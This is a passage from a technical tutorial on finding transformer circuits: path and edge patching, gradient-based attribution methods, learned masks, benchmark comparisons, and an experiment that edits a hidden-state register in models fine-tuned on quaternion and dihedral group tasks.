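Masking an edge always redistributes attention, so a natural control is to mask a different edge into the same reader, as Shih and colleagues did for their layer-22 attention edge. The control edge should have a similar attention weight. Masking an edge with a weight of 0.05 raises the other weights by only about 5%, so it is a poor test of the side effects of masking one with a weight of 0.6.

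### From edges to paths

A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output, and cutting an edge affects every path that includes it. In a model with 12 blocks in a row, where each block can read from all the earlier ones, there are 8 ways to get from the input to block 4, since a path can use or skip each of the three blocks before it. There are 16 ways to get from block 8 to the output, so the edge from block 4 to block 8 lies on 8 × 16 = 128 paths. A large effect from cutting that edge could come from any of those paths.

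Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 for a sender and chosen receivers. It usually takes four runs. The first two record the activations on the original and the changed input. The third uses the original input, but replaces the sender's output with its output on the changed input, and records what the receivers compute. The fourth puts those results into an otherwise normal run and measures the output. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), a study of a model that ranks search results, uses this four-run version.

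Procedures called "path patching" differ in the third run. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tests a single edge by holding all components off the tested path at their clean values, so the sender can influence the receiver only directly. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets those components vary. Its score for two heads therefore includes indirect paths through the components between them rather than testing the edge alone, and the paper states that a high score does not establish direct communication.

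Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Writing out the whole computation and giving every occurrence of the input its own label produces

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each label belongs to one path, so setting $x_3$ to the corrupted input and the rest to the clean input changes only the path that runs through both layers. To test the hypothesis that certain paths matter, the researcher gives those paths the clean input and all other paths a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

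Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because that followed "N" earlier. The standard explanation involves two heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and an "induction head" in the next layer uses that mark to find what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a small model with two layers of eight heads each, they measured how much of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions this explanation covered. On their scale, 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that the model's loss on every example stays the same.

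The standard explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match the last few tokens instead of only one raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then examined the remaining errors and found that one induction head also repeats certain words whatever precedes them. Adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The heads in the standard explanation work roughly as described, but its short list of paths left out most of what the induction heads contribute.

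### Isolating one path

Testing a set of paths still does not give the effect of each one. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (isolating path effects), follow a change along a single chain. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, they compute

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta m_a &= f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a)\\
\Delta m_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)\\
\Delta m_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)
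\end{aligned}$$

where $x_a'$ is the input of $a$ on the other prompt. They then add $\Delta m_c$ to the final sum from which the model computes its logits. Each component passes its change only to the next one on the path, whereas in edge patching the receiver's new output goes to everything that reads it.

In the earlier example, suppose a component C reads A, doubles it and adds the result to the output. Patching the edge S→A lowers A by 3, which lowers C by 6, so the output drops by 9. Isolating the paths shows that S→A→output accounts for 3 of this drop and S→A→C→output for 6.

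On the sentence with two names, the method found 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in a 2025 competition on locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers' report, describes its advantage as more precise tracing of information flow. One of the benchmark's scores measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, with 0 the best:

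| Method | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen2.5, two names | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Isolated paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Isolating paths did as well as edge patching on GPT-2 small and worse on the larger Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in Qwen2.5, which has many more layers and therefore many more paths. The benchmark also accepts only scores for edges, so they had to give each edge the summed scores of the paths it lies on, and these sums don't distinguish one path from another. The results are therefore a poor test of whether an isolated path is more informative than an edge. They show that finding the right paths in a deep model is hard, and for now the method is most useful for examining an edge a researcher already has reason to suspect.

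### The same edge at different positions

An edge from one head to another exists at every token of the prompt. A position-blind circuit that includes the edge includes it at every position, and the edge's score is the sum over all positions. Haklay and colleagues warn that scores of 100 at one position and −100 at another then cancel to 0, and that small effects at many positions can outweigh one large effect.

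Overrating edges with many small effects was about as common as cancellation. In GPT-2 small, on the sentence with two names, one ranking ordered edges by their total size over all positions and another by their largest score at any position. The two rankings disagreed on 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings from different samples of prompts disagreed on 3.6%.

Keeping positions separate also gave much smaller circuits. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits were as faithful as position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Most of the edges in a position-blind circuit are copies at positions where they have little effect.

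Prompts of different lengths make this harder, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject", and treat each span as one position. When a language model chose the spans for the task with years, without information about which tokens mattered, it put all four digits of the first year in one span. At small sizes, the resulting circuits were less faithful than those from spans that separated the century from the last two digits. Scores within a span are still totals, so opposite effects can cancel there too. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which would exclude many natural texts.

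Positions matter even more when a model tracks something that changes. If an apple moves three times in a text, one head might pass its location to another after the first move but not after the third. A score that ignores position would combine the three moves into one number, so to make a claim about an update, we have to specify the token positions at both ends of the edge.

### What a single-edge result supports

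Suppose corrupting one edge in the clean run removes 80% of the logit difference. That result applies to one contrast between prompts, with everything else in the run intact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these conditions matter for attention heads. It ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising, which leaves the rest of the model clean, and by denoising, which leaves the rest corrupted. For a sentence with two names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

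They did not test edges, but the explanation applies to them too. Later layers combine what arrives through an edge nonlinearly with everything else they receive. The more the two prompts differ, the more the measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model.

In the apple story, a researcher could therefore write that the edge from the Box 1 token to the token where the model predicts the next location matters when Box 0 replaces Box 1 and the rest of the model runs normally. The stronger claim that the model updates the apple's location through this edge would require evidence that the edge carries the location itself and that the model applies the next instruction to it.

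## Searching thousands of edges for candidates

The usual graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 component edges, so patching each of them on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than three million runs. Researchers therefore choose candidates first, either by writing a short list or by running a fast search, and then carefully patch only those edges.

A search can score each edge alone or judge several together, and this determines what kinds of route it can find. If four edges each carry a quarter of an effect and the quarters simply add up, scoring them one at a time finds all four. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, cutting one changes nothing, so both score zero. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show this problem. Two heads write $a$ and $b$, and an MLP block computes

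$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if only one head is set to 0, and drops to 0 if both are. This is an OR gate, and each search method treats it differently.

### A short list chosen in advance

The simplest method is to name the candidates before looking at the results and patch them one by one. Shih and colleagues scanned 38 candidates this way. For the apple story, the list might contain one attention edge per layer, from the token that states the apple's box to the token where the model makes its next-token prediction. This method measures each candidate exactly and leaves time to repeat the measurement with a second corruption and a matched control.

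The final test needs fresh prompts even when the list of candidate edges is short, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If none of 38 edges has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the largest estimate will be about 11 points on average. With 32,491 edges, it would be about 20 points.

Patching edges one at a time gives both inputs of the OR gate a score of zero. But a short list makes it practical to cut edges together too, because 38 edges form only 703 pairs, while all the edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million.

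### Greedy pruning

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and removes edges, working backwards from the output. At each receiver, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value on each with its value from the corrupted run. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$ since the previous step, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

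ACDC therefore tests each edge with all earlier removals in place, which is partway between scoring edges alone and scoring them jointly. On the OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first, because the other keeps the output at 1. It then keeps the second input, because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit works, but it makes a redundant pair look like a single decisive edge. Patching the remaining edge in the intact model would reveal the mistake, because the output would not change.

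The order of removal matters in real models too. Conmy and colleagues usually went from higher-numbered to lower-numbered heads within a layer, but got better results on the induction task with the opposite order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also lists the order as a setting that significantly affects performance.

The threshold strongly affects the size of the circuit. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 of 1,377 edges and a divergence of 0.33 from the full model, while a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2. ACDC applies the threshold to each removal separately, not to the total, so it can remove a route that is spread thinly over many edges. If ten edges each add 0.09 to the divergence and $\tau$ is 0.1, ACDC can remove all ten and raise the divergence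 by 0.9, because each removal passes the test.

ACDC did well on some known circuits. For the task of completing a span of years with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the sentence with two names, one of its circuits contained nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it left out the negative name movers. ACDC found those only at a threshold of about 0.004, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included many heads outside the 26.

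ACDC's main weakness today is its speed. In *Query Circuits* (2025), it took about five hours on an A100 graphics processor to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient methods took less than ten seconds, so the study left ACDC out of its main experiments. ACDC is still useful for refining a much smaller graph selected by a faster method.

### Gradient estimates

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of every patch from the slope of the score instead of running each patch. If a small change in an activation would raise the logit difference at a certain rate, multiplying that rate by the actual change between the two runs gives an estimate of the patch's effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from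 sender $s$ to receiver $r$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{s \to r} = \left(m_s^{\text{corrupted}} - m_s^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial LD}{\partial x_r}$$

where $m_s$ is the sender's output, $x_r$ is the receiver's input and $LD$ is the logit difference. The gradient comes from the clean run. Since $x_r$ is a sum, all edges into the same receiver share one gradient, and all edges out of the same sender share one difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every term, so 100 pairs of prompts need 300 passes for the whole graph.

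The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which fails badly when something is saturated. Suppose a head attends to one important position with a weight of $\sigma(q) = 1/(1+e^{-q})$, and each unit of weight adds 3 logits to the right answer's lead. In the clean run $q = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997. Corrupting one edge into the head's key lowers $q$ to −2 and the weight to 0.119, which costs 2.64 logits. But the slope at $q = 8$ is only 0.000335, so the estimated loss is

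$$3 \times 0.000335 \times 10 \approx 0.01$$

The estimate is about 260 times too small, and the edge would rank among thousands that do almost nothing.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many such false negatives among queries and keys in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. They developed a version called AtP\*, which recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. AtP\* also addresses errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.0 to the score directly and removes 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1, but overestimating the indirect part by 10% changes the total to 0.01. AtP\* computes the estimate repeatedly, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values, so the two parts are less likely to cancel every time. Kramár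 and colleagues tested individual components, not edges, but cancellation can affect edges in the same way.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, took a different approach. Their method, EAP-IG (IG for "integrated gradients"), replaces the single gradient with an average over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\hat{\Delta}^{\text{IG}}_{s \to r} = \left(m_s^{\text{corrupted}} - m_s^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial LD}{\partial x_r}\right|_{e_k}, \qquad e_k = e^{\text{corrupted}} + \tfrac{k}{K}\left(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

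Here $e$ is the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, which takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. The blends also allow KL divergence to be used as the score. EAP cannot use it because the divergence of the clean run from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero.

A more recent remedy adds the curvature of the score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the effect of a change $\delta$ as

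$$\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. They also use the ratio of the added term to the original estimate as a warning sign. For the saturated head, the remedies give the following results, assuming that $q$ moves evenly as the prompts blend:

| Method | Estimated loss in logits |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | 2.64 |
| First-order estimate | 0.01 |
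| Attention weight recomputed | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients, five blends | 2.25 |
| Curvature added, one step | 0.06 |
| Curvature added, five steps | 2.85 |

One step with curvature hardly helps here, but the warning ratio is about 5, far above the cutoff of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, so the researcher would know to patch this edge instead of relying on the estimate. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, that cutoff caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

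Recomputing the attention weight works perfectly in this example because the saturation is in the head itself. Zhang and Wang found that in real models most of the error arises further downstream. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In one of their cases, exact patching showed that a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small was the seventh most important head for the sentence with two names, with an effect of 0.765. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 would have missed it. Adding curvature raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

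Poor estimates of patching scores can still rank edges usefully. Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching scores on the Python documentation task. Yet EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept improved the results, and they recommend using the two methods in that order.

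However, a circuit that recovers familiar components may not work. Hanna and colleagues tested sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", which need a plural verb. EAP gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the input to the first MLP block. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input. When the researchers removed these dead ends from circuits of 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left. EAP-IG kept the essential edge and avoided the problem. It matched or beat EAP on all six tasks when both used the task's own score, though exact patching gave a much more faithful circuit for the sentence with two names.

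EAP scores each edge separately. Nanda warned from the start that attribution patching is a way to generate hypotheses and badly suited to studying how several patches interact. On the OR gate, the slope is zero for both inputs, so EAP misses both. EAP-IG also gives each edge its own score, but it measures the slopes as the whole input changes. If both inputs of the gate go from 0 to 1 together, the slope is 1 at the first two of five blends and 0 at the other three, so each input scores 0.4. EAP-IG can therefore list both edges even though patching either one alone has no effect. If the researcher then checks them only one at a time, both will look like false positives.

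EAP is now used mainly as a baseline, and EAP-IG is a common first choice. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still described EAP and its variants as the way to avoid patching every edge, but also pointed out that matched prompts are substantially harder to construct for behaviour that takes several steps. Gradient estimates have the same difficulty, because the patch they approximate needs matched prompts.

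### Learned masks

Instead of scoring edges and then selecting some, a researcher can train the selection itself. Each edge gets a number $w_{sr}$ between 0 and 1, and the receiver's input becomes

$$x_r = \sum_s \left( w_{sr}\, m_s + (1 - w_{sr})\, \tilde{m}_s \right)$$

where $\tilde{m}_s$ is the replacement value. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts all the mask values at once, rewarding predictions close to the full model's and penalising the number of open edges. At the end, the researcher rounds every value to 0 or 1.

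*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used this method on four standard tasks in GPT-2 small and found circuits that were consistently more faithful than those from earlier methods. The method also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, where circuits with 0.04% of the edges matched the full model's performance on one task. However, rounding may not leave a connected path from the input to the output, as *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) notes. That paper chose its rounding threshold to remove about 98% of the edges.

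Mask methods evaluate edges jointly, since the value of keeping one depends on which others are open, so they can find a distributed route that cutting any single edge would not reveal. But the penalty on size discourages keeping every edge of a redundant route. One input is enough to keep the OR gate's output at 1, so keeping both increases the penalty without changing the output. When Conmy and colleagues tried an older mask method on their gate, it recovered one input and several irrelevant nodes.

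DiscoGP, introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), adds a term that helps here. It adds random noise to the masks during training, can prune weights as well as edges, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The completeness term penalises the circuit if the edges left out can still do the task. Suppose that, for the gate, this penalty equals the output of the leftover edges. The total penalty is then $\lambda_c + \lambda_s$ for keeping one input, because the other still produces a 1, and $2\lambda_s$ for keeping both. DiscoGP would keep both if $\lambda_c$ is greater than $\lambda_s$, so the researcher's choice of these two numbers determines whether the route looks concentrated or redundant.

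In the original experiments, DiscoGP's circuits kept about 2% to 3% of the edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process sound. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that methods which optimise edges jointly tend to beat heuristic ones, and that DiscoGP is the best. A joint search still returns only one of possibly many circuits, and another run may return a different one.

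### How the methods compare

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on the sentence with two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, it built circuits of many sizes, starting from 0.1% of the edges, and measured their faithfulness. One score, CMD, is the distance from the full model's performance, the same measure used to compare isolated paths with edge patching, so lower is better. The other, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. Like faithfulness, CPR can exceed 1.

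EAP-IG did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching of every edge, which the gradient methods only approximate, was not always better than those methods. For Qwen2.5 on the sentence with two names, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.03. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it was slow, and the effects of cutting edges separately may not predict the effect of cutting thousands together.

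The second reason would favour joint methods, but the learned mask in the comparison, uniform gradient sampling, did not perform best either. It matched EAP-IG on the sentence with two names, with a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5 its CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.08 for plain EAP, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. Mueller and colleagues did not include Edge Pruning or DiscoGP among these baselines, so the comparison does not show whether joint selection is better in general.

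They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranks the right edges above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. The variant of EAP-IG that blends internal activations scored 0.81, the learned mask 0.74, the variant of EAP-IG that blends inputs 0.71, and exact patching only 0.28.

The best later entries combine methods. These are the CPR scores on the hidden test set from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the competition based on MIB:

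| Method | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen2.5, two names | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with better selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The average combines EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores. The last row comes from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which improved the choice of edges after scoring. Some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so the team removed edges whose sign was unstable. It also chose the whole set by integer programming instead of adding one edge at a time. This approach was among the best on CMD, scoring 0.02 and 0.01 for the two models on the sentence with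 two names.

In 2026, Zhang and Wang added curvature to the scores of individual edges, using five steps. Their method beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. But on the sentence with two names in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and their method had 2.15.

These scores are a reason to start with EAP-IG or a combination that includes it. But they rate whole circuits over a range of sizes, so a method can score well without ranking the most important edge first. The benchmark also has no task in which the model must follow an object through several changes, so its ranking of methods may not hold for multi-step updates.

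### When the edge is not on the list

Suppose a researcher tests 38 edges and the largest effect is 12%. This shows only that none of these edges has a large effect when cut alone. The computation may still be localised, because the decisive edge may be in a layer or at a position the researcher did not test, or the effect may be spread over several of the 38 edges.

Two more cuts help to separate these cases. One cuts all 38 edges together, and the other cuts every edge into the receiver that the list was about. The figures here are invented to show how the results might look:

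| Best single edge | All 38 together | Every edge into the receiver | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 90% | 92% | The effect is spread over edges on the list |
| 12% | 15% | 92% | Most of the effect enters through edges that the list left out |
| 12% | 15% | 18% | The effect mostly bypasses this receiver, or other parts compensate |

The second row may still have one decisive edge, which a longer list of candidates could include. Cutting many edges together also requires matched controls.

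A ranking from gradients creates the same problem when the researcher patches only the edges at the top. Kramár and colleagues recommend exactly patching components in ranked order to remove false positives, then patching random subsets of the remaining components to check for large effects the ranking missed. If one of the remaining components has a large effect, subsets that contain it should on average change the output more than subsets that do not. With enough subsets, the researcher can calculate a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be. The researcher could run the same check on edges with far less computation than patching all 32,491 would take.

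## Testing whether the model updates an edited state

Before searching for the edges that carry an update, a researcher has to show that the model performs one. Suppose the apple is in Box 1 and the next instruction moves the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. The researcher edits the model's internal record so that the apple is in Box 3. If the model updates the edited record, it should answer "Box 2". If it answers "Box 3", the edit has changed the answer, but perhaps only by making those words more likely. Even "Box 2" is weak evidence by itself, because the edit could happen to favour it. The evidence would be much stronger if the answer changed to "Box 5" when the instruction moved the contents to Box 5 instead.

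Shih and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model with 7 billion parameters. They used an abstract task instead of the boxes, one in which they could calculate the correct next state after any edit.

### Two tasks that differ in one rule

Each state has a visible part, made of two bits $x$ and $y$, and a hidden bit $h$. For example, (11, 0) is the state with both visible bits at 1 and the hidden bit at 0. The moves Q and W flip $x$, and T and Z flip $y$, so counting moves is enough to work out the visible part, but the hidden bit depends on their order.

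The rule for the hidden bit comes from a group, a set of elements with a multiplication that can always be undone. Shih and colleagues used the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8, the only two groups of eight elements in which the order of multiplication matters. States and moves are elements of the group, and each move multiplies the current state on the left.

We write Q as $a$ and T as $b$, with W and Z as their inverses. Every state is then $\pm a^x b^y$, with a plus sign when the hidden bit is 0 and a minus sign when it is 1. In both groups, $a^2 = -1$ and $ba = -ab$. The groups differ only in $b^2$, which is $-1$ in Q8 and $1$ in D8.

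From (00, 0), applying T and then Q gives $ab$, which is (11, 0). Applying Q and then T gives $ba = -ab$, which is (11, 1). The two orders give the same visible part but different hidden bits.

Now take the sequence T Q T Q T T in both groups:

| Move | Visible part | Element in Q8 | Hidden bit in Q8 | Element in D8 | Hidden bit in D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 01 | $b$ | 0 | $b$ | 0 |
| Q | 11 | $ab$ | 0 | $ab$ | 0 |
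| T | 10 | $a$ | 0 | $-a$ | 1 |
| Q | 00 | $-1$ | 1 | $1$ | 0 |
| T | 01 | $-b$ | 1 | $b$ | 0 |
| T | 00 | $1$ | 0 | $1$ | 0 |

The hidden bits first differ at the third move, where the product is $b \cdot ab = -ab^2$, which equals $a$ in Q8 and $-a$ in D8. They agree again by the sixth move, so we can't tell from the final answer to this sequence which rule a model has learned.

Multiplying out all the cases gives the complete rule. Here $\oplus$ is addition with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, and $x$, $y$ and $h$ are the values before the move:

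| Move | New hidden bit in Q8 | New hidden bit in D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | $h \oplus x$ | $h \oplus x$ |
| T | $h \oplus x \oplus y$ | $h \oplus x$ |
| W | $h \oplus x \oplus 1$ | $h \oplus x \oplus 1$ |
| Z | $h \oplus x \oplus y \oplus 1$ | $h \oplus x$ |

### Editing the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, separately on each group. Each group's training set had 11,346 items, built from 3,782 sequences of one to six moves. The prompt lists all the moves, and the model learns to write the state after each one before giving the final state. It writes each state as two letters, one for the visible part and one for the hidden bit (P for 0, R for 1).

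The edit changes the residual stream at the token for the current hidden bit, just before layer 12 of 28. To construct it, the researchers averaged the residual stream at that token over many prompts, separately for each of the eight states. Call the average for state $s$ $\mu(s)$, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the state with the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit. The edited activation is

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

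where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a subspace $U$ of 16 dimensions. This makes it a rank-16 edit, in a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. The text does not change: a printed P is still a P, even when the edited activation now encodes R.

$U$ comes from the difference between the averages for the two hidden values, taken once for each visible part. Four visible parts give only four differences, so the description doesn't explain where the other dimensions come from. This probably matters little, because the edit reaches full strength with one dimension in Q8 and two in D8. In D8, using only the leading dimension moves the model away from the edited state's continuation, so the direction that varies most with the hidden bit isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

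If the model computes from this part of the activation, it is a register, a small part of an activation that holds a state value which later computation reads and updates. The first score for this is register agreement:

$$R = P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(m\tilde{s})\big)$$

Here $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ is the next hidden bit that the model predicts and $h(m\tilde{s})$ is the right one if move $m$ acts on the edited state. Counterfactual Update Selectivity (CUS) subtracts how often the model still follows the original state:

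$$\text{CUS} = P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(m\tilde{s})\big) - P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(ms)\big)$$

Both scores use only items where the two states lead to different next bits. This includes every item in these groups, because reversing the sign of a state reverses the sign of its product with any move. With only two possible bits, CUS is $2R - 1$. It is 1 if the model always follows the edited state, 0 if it guesses and −1 if it ignores the edit.

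Register agreement was 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8 on 400 held-out items, with the correct trace supplied up to the edited token. CUS was 0.595 in Q8 and 0.825 in D8. Editing an equal number of random dimensions gave an agreement of about 0.02, as did editing dimensions perpendicular to $U$.

The random edits are a weaker control than they appear. They match the real edit in rank, but Shih and colleagues do not report matching its length. If the random edits project the same difference onto 16 random dimensions out of 3,584, they would keep only about $\sqrt{16/3584}$, or 7%, of the difference's length. Their agreement of 0.02 would then be close to the result of not editing at all.

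### Ruling out a fixed answer

Take the Q8 state (11, 0) and edit it to (11, 1). The right next bits are:

| Next move | Q | T | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From the edited state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only pushed the model towards answering 1 would look successful after T and W, and fail after Q and Z. A researcher who tried only T would see the answer change from 0 to 1 and might conclude that the model had updated the edited state.

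The move-swap control tests for this. It uses items on which the actual move $m$ and an alternative move $m'$ lead from the edited state to different bits, and measures

$$T = P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(m\tilde{s})\big) - P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(m'\tilde{s})\big)$$

If the answer after the edit were unrelated to the move, $T$ would be about 0. It was 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8, so the model gave the right bit for the actual move on about 79% and 84% of these items. The D8 test is less varied because W is the only move whose effect on the hidden bit differs from the others, so every usable swap compares W with one of the other three.

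A second concern is that the inserted activation might already contain the next answer. The prompt lists all the moves before the trace starts, so by the time the model writes one state it could have worked out the next. In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers took the activation from a single real occurrence of the counterfactual state, in a prompt where the next bit was different from the one the current move requires. For example, they could take (11, 1) from a Q8 prompt where Q came next, so that the next bit was 0, and insert it where T comes next and the right bit is 1. The score is

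$$L = P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h(m\tilde{s})\big) - P\big(\hat{h}_{t+1} = h_{\text{src}}\big)$$

where $h_{\text{src}}$ is the next bit in the prompt that supplied the activation. In Q8, the model followed the current move on 79.75% of items and the inserted continuation on 20.25%, so $L$ was 0.595. In D8, the figures were 90.25% and 9.75%, for an $L$ of 0.805.

Neither control rules out a model that computes the next bit from the original state and then inverts it. Flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, so such a model would get exactly the same scores. A fixed push could not produce this inversion, because the next bit would have to be raised in some cases and lowered in others, depending on the move and the visible part. The edit therefore has to interact with the rest of the computation under either mechanism. A task with more possible states, such as the seven boxes,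 would be a harder test because a wrong mechanism would have many more ways to give a wrong answer.

### What training on the trace adds

Shih and colleagues compared three versions of the model. One was the pretrained model without fine-tuning, and another learned from the same move sequences but saw only the final states. The third was the one described so far, trained on the full trace. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value from the activations. The current hidden bit was readable with perfect accuracy at the edited token in all three versions, but this means nothing because the bit is printed there. The next hidden bit is more informative, since the model has to compute it:

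| Training | Best probe accuracy for the next bit, Qwen (Q8 / D8) | Register agreement, Qwen (Q8 / D8) | Register agreement, Mistral (Q8 / D8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 / 0.748 | About chance | 0.501 / 0.536 |
| Final states only | 0.515 / 0.757 | About chance | 0.505 / 0.443 |
| Full trace | 0.965 / 0.963 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.927 / 0.943 |

Chance here is 0.5, much higher than the 0.02 from random edits, because the other two versions cannot compute the next bit and are guessing. The model trained on traces can compute it, and continues from the original state when an edit has no effect. In D8, probes could read the next bit from those two versions about 75% of the time, but editing the current bit had no consistent effect. A probe can therefore partly read a value from a model that does not update it in this way.

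The comparison supports the claim that training on traces creates the editable register, but it doesn't show that the version trained on final states tracks no state. The test requires writing the next entry in a trace, which that version never learned to do. It might have found the final state without needing intermediate states, like the models of Li and colleagues that combine neighbouring reshufflings.

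The last column comes from a replication with Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Its move-swap and conflicting-continuation scores were between 0.84 and 0.89. Mistral did almost as well in Q8 as in D8, so the lower agreement in Qwen is not an unavoidable result of the Q8 rule. The researchers did not look for the edges that carry the update in Mistral.

### When the model writes its own trace

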